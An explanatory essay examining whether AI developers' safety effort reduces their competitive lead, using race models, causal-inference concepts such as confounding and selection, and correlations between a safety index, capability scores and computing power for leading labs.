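# Does safety effort cost AI developers their lead? Confounders and natural experiments

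## The claim that caution costs the lead, and what it would take to show it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each devotes some staff, computing power and time to making its models safe. They test for dangerous abilities, train the models to behave as intended, and hold back a release when the tests go badly. A developer's safety effort is all of this, including the releases it gives up. Its lead is its position relative to rivals, usually measured by the capability of its best model. Many people inside and outside the industry believe that safety effort reduces the lead, so that a careful company falls behind a careless one.

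In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition on slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no single company could ease off alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain from shared restraint, but anyone who shows restraint alone loses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the company's safety work makes its commercial pressure "even harder" (Fortune, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as fact that developing human-level AI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than developing it safely.

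The reasoning behind the claim is simple and has some merit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI. A safer product needs more testing and research, and it limits what the company can build. If the same people and money could have produced a less constrained system sooner, caution causes delay. That delay matters when the first company to market locks in customers and gets early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. The sums involved have since grown. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, on which the leading companies can profit only by outpacing competitors. But Askell and colleagues themselves point out that the argument is weaker than it looks, because first-mover advantages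 do not always exist and a latecomer can learn from the front-runner's research for free.

### The cost in race models

Game theorists have turned this reasoning into mathematics many times. In the best-known version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice* (a journal version followed in 2016), describe $n$ teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, meaning its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team also chooses a level of safety precautions $s$, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Then

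$$\text{score} = c - s,$$

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and ends in disaster with probability $1-s$. Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its "enmity": at $e=0$ it does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

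Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, but also the chance that its win ends in disaster. Balancing the two, each team chooses a safety level of $s=\mu/(en)$, or total safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and $\mu=1$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the level drops to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent.

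The minus sign in $c-s$ makes safety costly, and Armstrong and colleagues put it there by definition rather than estimating it from any company's record. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who extend the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, also write that Armstrong and colleagues "assume" that higher safety is costly and slows a team down. The model is useful for working out how teams will behave if safety is costly, but it can't show whether safety is costly.

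Later models also assume, in different ways, that caution puts a competitor at a disadvantage. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety procedures pay a fee and move at speed 1, while teams that ignore them move faster. The paper uses a model because there was not yet enough data. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) calls the extra speed of unsafe teams a "free parameter". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states deciding whether to pause, and write that safety "acts as a tax on capability". In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed rate and that each firm chooses only how fast to go, so a firm can be careful only by going slower.

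Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more explicit about the mechanism. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so whatever goes to safety has to come from the other two. In Gan's baseline, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and the company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One more percentage point for capability research shortens this by 0.11 months, so moving the entire safety share there would save only about half a month. That is surprisingly little for a model with the trade-off built in, although it leaves out caution that takes the form of waiting. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

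Gan also assumes that total computing power grows at the same rate whatever the company does, and leaves customers out of the company's payoff. The model therefore excludes the possibility that a company attracts customers by being safe and buys chips with the revenue.

### The case that safety effort pays

People who hold the opposite view think such companies do exist, and they usually have Anthropic in mind. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. By September 2026 even a critic, Karpf, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company "is currently winning that AI race". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a developer shows that it can build carefully and succeed commercially, and so makes safety something companies compete on.

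One successful company proves little, so the proposed explanations for its success deserve more attention. The best of them is probably reliability. Businesses that build products on a model want to know how it will behave. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were enterprises worried about unpredictable behaviour and invented facts. Some of the training that keeps a model from doing harm also teaches it to do what the user asked for. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with this kind of training, to models of similar size without it. For these customers, some of the safety team's work improves the product itself. Trust is another possible explanation, but it works more slowly. As Askell and colleagues note, unsafe products damage a company's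 reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation, but buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and with complex AI systems they often can't.

Safety effort may also help a developer attract and keep staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. The available figures are consistent with this. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire in which engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over two years, against 67 percent at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) published data from the firm Zeki showing that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. If good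 researchers are the scarcest input, an advantage of this size could make up for a lot of effort spent on safety.

Anthropic's ability to attract and keep staff could also have nothing to do with safety. DeepMind's retention rate of 78 percent was nearly the same as Anthropic's. People also like to join fast-growing companies, whatever their safety policies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* quotes SignalFire's researchers, who expected some of the movement anyway because Anthropic "is the hot new startup".

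Amodei argues in the same essay that responsible practices win recruits and sometimes customers, and that at many points the company gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. These claims are compatible. Particular decisions may set the company back while the policy as a whole helps it, or the benefits may be real but smaller than the losses. We can't tell which from the mechanisms alone.

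### Three questions that people run together

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions:

- Does a safety measure make a given model worse?
- Does it delay the model's release?
- Does it change the developer's rank among its rivals?

The term "safety tax", or "alignment tax", belongs to the first two and means the capability, speed or computing power that a developer loses by adding a safety measure to a given model. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, the safe version performs as well as the unsafe one, so there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one, while at the maximum tax the safe version loses all its performance. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts safety techniques similarly, by performance, cost and date.

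None of these quantities is a change in rank. Leike recalls that alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and that a later model needed about three because the team could reuse its data and code. A three-month delay loses the developer its place only if some rival is less than three months behind and is not spending a similar period on similar training. A developer can also fall behind because of safety work that has no measurable effect on its finished model. If a company's fifty best researchers spend a year on oversight instead of on better training methods, testing the finished model with and without its safeguards will not reveal the loss, which is the better model the company never trained. Such a test would also miss any gains in customers or staff. Experiments on single models can therefore measure a safety tax quite precisely without showing whether safety effort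 changes a developer's rank.

Leike gives an example that seems to bear directly on rank, at least if rank means adoption and not capability. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards, which got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. Leike adds that "this is only correlation", since the products differed in several other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free. Nobody observed how widely DALL·E 2 would have spread without its safeguards, so we can't tell how much they reduced adoption.

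### What an effect is, and what can pass for one

That unseen comparison defines a *causal effect*. The causal effect of safety effort on the lead is the difference between a developer's lead and the lead it would have had with a different safety effort, all else unchanged. Likewise, the effect of an aspirin is the difference between someone's headache an hour after taking it and the headache they would have had at that hour without it. Nobody observes both outcomes, so researchers compare different people or companies, which tend to differ in more ways than the one being studied.

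A *confounder* influences both things under comparison, so they can correlate even if neither affects the other. Children with big feet read better than children with small feet, because older children have bigger feet and more years of school. Among AI developers, the obvious candidate is resources, meaning money, chips and skilled people. A rich company can afford both a large safety team and a large training run.

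*Reverse causation* means that the supposed result influences the supposed cause. Here, a developer that is comfortably ahead may feel free to take its time over safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found a similar pattern in a laboratory game, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Players chose unsafe development less when they were ahead and more when they were behind.

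A *mediator* is a step through which a cause produces its effect. Coffee late in the evening makes people tired the next day by reducing their sleep, so it would look harmless in a comparison of people who all slept equally long. Customers who come because of a developer's reputation for safety are also a mediator, and an analyst who compares only developers with equal revenue removes that part of the effect. Resources are hard to handle because money that a company raised for unrelated reasons is a confounder, money that it earned through its safety record is a mediator, and its total funds include both.

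A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by comparing only some of the cases. Old houses seem better built than new ones, partly because the shoddy old ones fell down long ago. A list of leading AI developers likewise omits any company that failed because it spent too much or too little on safety.

The possible causal links can be drawn as a diagram with three boxes, labelled "resources", "safety effort" and "lead". Arrows run from resources to both safety effort and the lead. The disputed arrow runs from safety effort to the lead, and it might be positive, negative or absent. Even without that arrow, safety effort and the lead would rise and fall together, because resources drive both. Reverse causation would be an arrow from the lead to safety effort. Customers and staff, as mediators, would be boxes on the path from safety effort to the lead.

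### How an omitted cause can flip the sign

The size of the distortion follows from a standard formula. Let $L$ be the lead, $S$ safety effort and $R$ resources, and suppose that

$$L = \beta S + \gamma R + \text{influences unrelated to } S \text{ and } R.$$

Here $\beta$ is the true effect of safety effort, and $\gamma$ is what one unit of resources adds to the lead. An analyst who leaves out resources and fits a straight line to safety effort and lead will find

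$$\text{observed slope} = \beta + \gamma\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

$\delta$ is the slope of resources on safety effort, or how many more units of resources a developer has, on average, for each extra unit of safety effort. The omitted-variable bias is $\gamma\delta$, which is zero only if resources have no effect on the lead or no linear relation to safety effort.

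In an invented case, safety effort reduces a developer's lead, with $\beta=-1$ and $\gamma=3$. Safety effort equals resources plus independent noise, $S=R+U$, where $R$ has variance 1 and $U$ has variance 0.25. Then $\delta = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, and the observed slope is $-1 + 3\times 0.8 = +1.4$, so safety effort appears to increase the lead even though it reduces it.

For example, suppose one company has 2 units of resources and 2 of safety effort, which gives it a lead of $-2+6=4$. Another has 1 of each and a lead of $-1+3=2$. The safer company is ahead, but its lead would have been 5 if it had cut its safety effort to 1.

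Adding more companies to the sample does not help, because the slope would still be 1.4 with a million of them. Comparing developers with equal resources would help, as would finding changes in $U$, the part of safety effort that does not depend on resources. If $U$ rises by one unit while resources stay fixed, the lead falls by one, which is the true effect. A natural experiment can provide such a change, because it is an event outside a developer's control that changes its safety effort almost at random. Without one, the raw comparison would have the right sign only if the variance of $U$ were above 2, twice the variance of resources.

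The same reversal occurs in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams and full enmity, each team sets its safety at half its capability (as long as capability is below 2), because a strong team can take precautions that would leave a weak one too far behind. Teams with capabilities of 1.6 and 0.8 choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.4, and score 0.8 and 0.4. The safer team wins even though safety slows every team down by definition in this model. In the formula, $\beta=-1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=2$, so an observer of many such races would find a slope of $+1$ and might well conclude that caution helps teams win.

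The bias can also run the other way. Suppose that safety effort helps, with $\beta=+1$, but that the developers with the most resources are the least careful, so that $S=-R+U$ with the same variances as before. Then $\delta=-0.8$ and the observed slope is $1-2.4=-1.4$, which makes a real benefit look like a harm. This could happen if a group that starts a company for the sake of safety begins with few chips, while an established technology firm begins with many and gives safety less thought.

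## What the raw comparison of nine developers shows

If safety effort causes developers to lose their lead, the most careful ones should tend to trail. Testing this requires measures of safety effort and capability for the same companies at the same time. No developer publishes its full safety effort, so the obvious substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade the safety practices of leading AI companies twice a year, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026.

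To measure capability, the research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose from 142.7 in December 2024 to 161.3 in April 2026, so one point represents a little under a month of progress at the frontier. The table pairs each company's safety score with the ECI of the best model it had released by June 3. The last column is the squared difference between the company's safety and capability ranks.

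| Developer | Safety index | Best scored model | ECI (confidence interval) | Safety rank | ECI rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 (154.6–165.9) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Muse Spark | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
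| Z.ai | 0.88 | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 (147.3–156.8) | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 (150.8–160.4) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 (148.8–161.3) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.3 (132.2–139.5) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The two orders are nearly the same. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 10, and with $n=9$ companies

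$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 10}{9\times 80} \approx 0.92.$$

Two entries involve a judgement call. xAI's best model by June 3 was Grok 4.20, from February. Its newer Grok 4.3 Beta, from April, scores only 148.9, and using it instead would raise the correlation to 0.95. Mistral's entry is a model from May 2025. The only newer Mistral model that Epoch AI has scored, Magistral Small 1.1 from June 2025, is slightly weaker, at 133. To overtake DeepSeek, Mistral would have needed to gain more than 14 points in about a year, roughly the leaders' pace, which seems unlikely for a company this far behind, though not impossible. This hardly matters here, because the correlation is still 0.90 if Mistral and DeepSeek swap places and 0.88 if Mistral is left out.

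The raw comparison goes strongly against the claim but doesn't refute it, because a common cause such as computing capacity could produce the same pattern even if safety effort reduced every developer's lead. Anthropic might have scored 163 by June if it had moved its safety researchers to capability work, and nothing in the table is evidence against that. For the same reason, the table is poor evidence that safety effort helps developers get ahead.

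Which developer is first on a given day depends a lot on release schedules. In the top two rows, Anthropic has the best safety score and is three ECI points, or about two and a half months, behind its closest rival. A defender of the claim could cite that gap, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, six days after the cut-off, and it scored 161.0, almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro. Seventeen models have held the top spot since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, for a median of about seven weeks each.

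### The previous edition of the index

The first edition of the index, in November 2024, graded only six companies. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach 0.83 before the probability of getting it by chance falls below one in twenty. The Winter 2025 edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, is a better check because it graded eight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came first, second and third on safety, xAI fourth, Meta sixth and Alibaba last. Among models released by the end of November 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI, at 153.4. OpenAI followed with 150.5, Anthropic with 149.6, xAI with 147.1, Alibaba and DeepSeek with about 145 each, Z.ai with 141.0 and Meta with 133.0.

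The rank correlation for that edition is 0.69 or 0.74, depending on whether Z.ai or DeepSeek, which both had a D, came fifth. It is positive, as in summer 2026, but weaker. The safest company was only third in capability, and Alibaba was last on safety but fifth in capability.

Meta accounts for some of the change. In half a year it rose from last to fourth in capability, when Muse Spark replaced its Llama 4 models, and from sixth to fourth on safety. This fits the idea that safety and capability rise together, but new management could well have improved both the models and the safety practices without either affecting the other. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers saw a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI "after the leadership reshuffle". xAI fell from fourth to seventh on safety, while its best ECI score rose by seven points and its capability rank slipped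 by one place.

### What the grades measure

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence in their fields and give each company a letter grade for each domain. They grade against an absolute standard, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. No company scored above a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

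Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing would get about the same grade for risk assessment as one that doesn't test at all.

The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they are also the five companies with the highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with scores, this match would occur once in 126 times. Answering raises a score directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators, and indirectly, because the answers fill gaps in the public record. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, don't publish a whistleblower policy, but their answers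 let the reviewers credit them for some of the details. Companies with more to show are presumably also more willing to answer, so the survey can't explain the whole gap in scores. xAI skipped the survey for the first time in this edition and fell three places, but it also had the scandal over Grok generating sexualised images of real people, including minors.

Leaving out the information-sharing domain, which holds ten of the disclosure indicators, gives a rough check of how much disclosure matters. The rank correlation with ECI is 0.95 for that domain alone and 0.93 for the other five, so the pattern doesn't depend on that domain. The test is only partial, because disclosure also affects the grades in the other five.

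A more basic problem is that the 37 indicators cover practices, and none measures the share of computing power or staff that a company devotes to safety. A company earns credit for a whistleblower policy that has almost no effect on its capabilities, while a six-month delay could set it back considerably without appearing in a policy document.

Suppose one company has 5,000 employees and assigns 100 of them to safety, while another has 500 employees and assigns 50. The first will probably publish more evaluations and research, and get the better grade. But the second diverts 10 percent of its workforce, and the first only 2 percent. If diverting people slows a company down, the second is slowed more, even if its grade is worse. The Future of Life Institute describes the index's purpose as creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Grading visible practices makes sense for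 that purpose, but the index was not designed to measure how much safety work slows a company down.

The capability column is also biased, because ECI mostly covers models that outsiders can use. A company that holds back its best model therefore looks less capable than it is. In spring 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The public got a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, only in June. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos, so the table uses Opus 4.8 for Anthropic, even though the company already had a stronger model. Forgone releases count as safety effort, so some safety effort automatically lowers a company's ECI score. This biases the comparison towards the claim that safety effort makes developers lose their lead, but the correlation between safety effort and capability is still strongly positive.

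### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are results on safety benchmarks, standard tests of behaviors such as refusing dangerous requests and giving truthful answers. Some of these tests may just measure how capable a model is. If so, developers with more capable models would get better safety grades for that reason, and the correlation would partly compare capability with itself.

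Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* on models of that time, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. Then they found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most (the first principal component). It captured 71 percent of the variation, so a model's score on it summarises its general capability fairly well. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

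| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
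| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |

For comparison, different capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore about as good at measuring capability as a typical capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues also found that scores on these two benchmarks correlated with the computing power used in training, at 0.82 and 0.83. A developer could raise its score on either by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

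In the lower half of the table, more capable models did worse on sycophancy, and the measures of bias and calibration error had little to do with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while tests of how it behaves often don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. A safety grade could therefore rise or fall with capability, depending on which benchmarks it includes.

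The models in the study are now far behind the frontier, and developers have changed how they train for safety, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But the 2026 grades show a similar pattern at the extremes. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest safety benchmark results and that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse. Those are the top two and bottom two companies by ECI. The institute's benchmarks, which include HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, differ from the ones above.

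Still, benchmarks can't be the main reason for the correlation of 0.92. With equal weights, the four benchmark indicators would make up about 7 percent of a company's overall score. The current harms domain also correlates less strongly with ECI (0.72) than the whole index does, because it includes real incidents and military use. The other five domains together correlate with ECI at 0.98. Capable developers get better grades mainly for their testing, published frameworks and governance.

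### Who gets graded

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies mainly for their position in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of models, and their continued investment in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though it had no model in the top ten at the time. Most of the companies were therefore selected for capability, which is the outcome under study.

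An invented example shows what this can do. Nine developers have resources of 2, 3 or 4 units and a safety effort of 0, 1 or 2 units, in every combination. Each unit of safety effort costs one unit of lead, so a developer's lead is its resources minus its safety effort:

| | Safety effort 0 | Safety effort 1 | Safety effort 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources 4** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Resources 3** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
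| **Resources 2** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Across all nine developers, the average lead falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as safety effort rises, so each unit of effort truly reduces the lead by 1. If a panel grades only developers with a lead of at least 3, three remain. Two make no safety effort and have an average lead of 3.5, and the third has a safety effort of 1 and a lead of 3. The reduction now appears to be only 0.5, because the only careful developer left was rich enough to stay near the front despite its safety effort, and the panel excludes those whose safety effort pushed their lead below 3.

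Selection on capability can therefore partly hide any harm that safety effort does to a developer's lead, but it wouldn't create a strong positive correlation by itself. If safety effort had no effect in the example, every developer's lead would equal its resources, and the graded developers would show no relation between safety effort and lead. Something else must have produced the correlation of 0.92. A common cause may raise both, a larger lead may increase safety effort, or safety effort may increase the lead.

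The index also leaves out some capable companies. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had a model with an ECI of 151.4 by June 3, ahead of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. If the index had included Moonshot and given it the worst grade of all, the correlation would be 0.84. A very cautious company that released no models would be missing from the index, Arena and ECI, even though caution should set such a company back the most.

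### Nine companies that copy one another

Even with only nine companies, a correlation of 0.92 is unlikely to be due to luck alone. There are 362,880 ways to order nine companies, and only 238 of them (about one in 1,500) match a given order at least this closely.

Errors in the scores add some uncertainty. The confidence interval for Grok 4.20 runs from 148.8 to 161.3, so xAI could plausibly rank anywhere from second to eighth in capability. If it were second, the correlation would be 0.70. Z.ai's safety score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba's, so one reviewer's change of mind could reverse their order.

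The calculation of one in 1,500 also assumes that the nine companies are independent of each other, which they aren't. Several developers make their safety commitments conditional on what competitors do, so one company's decision can change the practices of others. Many of them are also subject to the same European and American rules. The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, and to that extent the three companies count as a single observation about China.

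A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The standard approximation for a confidence interval around a correlation $r$ converts it to $z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts the results back. For $r=0.92$:

| Number of independent companies | 95 percent interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.18 to 0.99 |
| 4 | −0.37 to almost 1 |

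Nobody knows how many independent data points the nine developers amount to. If it is as few as four, the data don't settle whether the correlation is positive. In the extreme case, the developers would form just two groups whose members copy one another, such as the four big American developers at the top of the index and everyone else. Either one group would be ahead on both measures or each would be ahead on one, so chance alone would produce the observed pattern half the time.

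More editions of the index will be of limited help because they mostly grade the same companies again. Statistical adjustment is also difficult. An analyst controlling for computing capacity, funding, founding purpose, home country and open release would have to estimate seven numbers from nine companies, including the effect of safety effort and a baseline, so almost any answer would fit the data.

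## Computing power, money and talent as common causes

Even with so few companies, an analyst can consider separately how much of the correlation between safety effort and capability each common cause might explain. Computing power comes first because it is the only one with comparable estimates for several developers.

A developer with more chips can do larger training runs and more of the small experiments that help researchers decide which ideas to try at scale. It can also do more safety work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means running it many thousands of times, and some safeguards use a second model to read everything the first one writes. When chips are scarce, safety work takes them away from training runs and paying customers, so a developer with plenty of chips gives up less by doing it.

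### Five developers' computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. SpaceXAI is xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The last three columns rank the developers on computing power, the safety index and ECI.

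| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Computing rank | Safety rank | ECI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The evidence behind the estimates varies widely in quality, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, was close to the first, at 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, so the figure is one company's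 guess about a competitor. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips the parent company owns but has to guess how many go to the AI lab. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of Google's total, and Epoch AI calls its range for Meta "vibe-sy".

Anthropic's position is especially uncertain. It had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical power, according to the memo, but reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025 ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google. If the spending ratio were the better measure of relative computing power, Anthropic would have had about 0.73 million H100-equivalents and ranked below Meta.

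December 2025 is a reasonable date for this comparison because the developers released the models behind the ECI scores between February and May 2026 and probably did much of the training around the turn of the year. The order may have changed since. In the spring Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Adding those to Anthropic's December figure would bring it to about 1.5 million, nearly level with DeepMind's. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that OpenAI's has been growing more slowly, tripling each year.

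### Adjusting for computing power

One way to adjust for computing power is to compare developers with similar numbers of chips. In two such pairs, the developer with the better safety score also has the better model. The estimated ranges for Anthropic's and Meta's chip counts overlap heavily. Anthropic has twice Meta's safety score and was 3.7 ECI points ahead, or about three months of progress. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also close in computing power, and OpenAI, which has a slightly better safety score, was about six points ahead. But Meta had rebuilt its AI lab only months earlier, so comparing it with Anthropic also means comparing a new research team with an established one.

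A *partial correlation* uses all five developers. It is the correlation that remains between two things after removing what each shares with a third. Write $S$ for safety effort, $L$ for the lead and $C$ for computing power. The ranks in the table give correlations of 0.9 between safety and capability, 0.7 between safety and computing power, and 0.9 between capability and computing power. Then

$$r_{SL\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SL}-r_{SC}\,r_{LC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{LC}^2)}} = \frac{0.9-0.7\times 0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.49)(1-0.81)}} \approx 0.87.$$

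Adjusting for computing power lowers the correlation between safety and capability only from 0.9 to 0.87, so computing power seems to explain almost none of the relation.

This result depends on ranking Google DeepMind above Anthropic in computing power. If Anthropic had slightly more, which the intervals allow, the computing ranks would match the capability ranks exactly, with OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The correlation with computing power would rise to 0.9 for safety and to 1 for capability. The formula would then become zero divided by zero, because computing power would predict the whole capability ranking and leave nothing for safety to explain.

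Other swaps are possible. Each probability below is the chance that the two named developers' true order is the reverse of the order of their median estimates. The probabilities are rough and are based on the assumption that Epoch AI's errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Order of computing power | Probability | Partial correlation of safety and capability |
|---|---|---|
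| Order of the medians | – | 0.87 |
| DeepMind ahead of OpenAI | about 40% | 0.84 |
| Meta ahead of Anthropic | about 30% | 0.95 |
| Anthropic ahead of DeepMind | about 20% | undefined, nothing left to explain |

So there is about a one in five chance that the two developers are in the wrong order, in which case the result disappears. Even if the medians are right, five companies is a very small sample. The approximation used for the nine developers gives a confidence interval of −0.56 to almost 1 here, since adjusting for a variable reduces the effective sample size by one.

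Ranks also exaggerate small differences. DeepMind, Meta and xAI are within 0.8 ECI points of each other, less than a month of progress, but each gap between them counts as a full rank. With the actual safety scores, ECI scores and computing estimates in place of ranks, the raw correlation is 0.73 and the partial correlation only 0.44. The partial correlation also depends heavily on which model represents Anthropic. It would be 0.74 with Claude Fable 5, which was released just after the cut-off.

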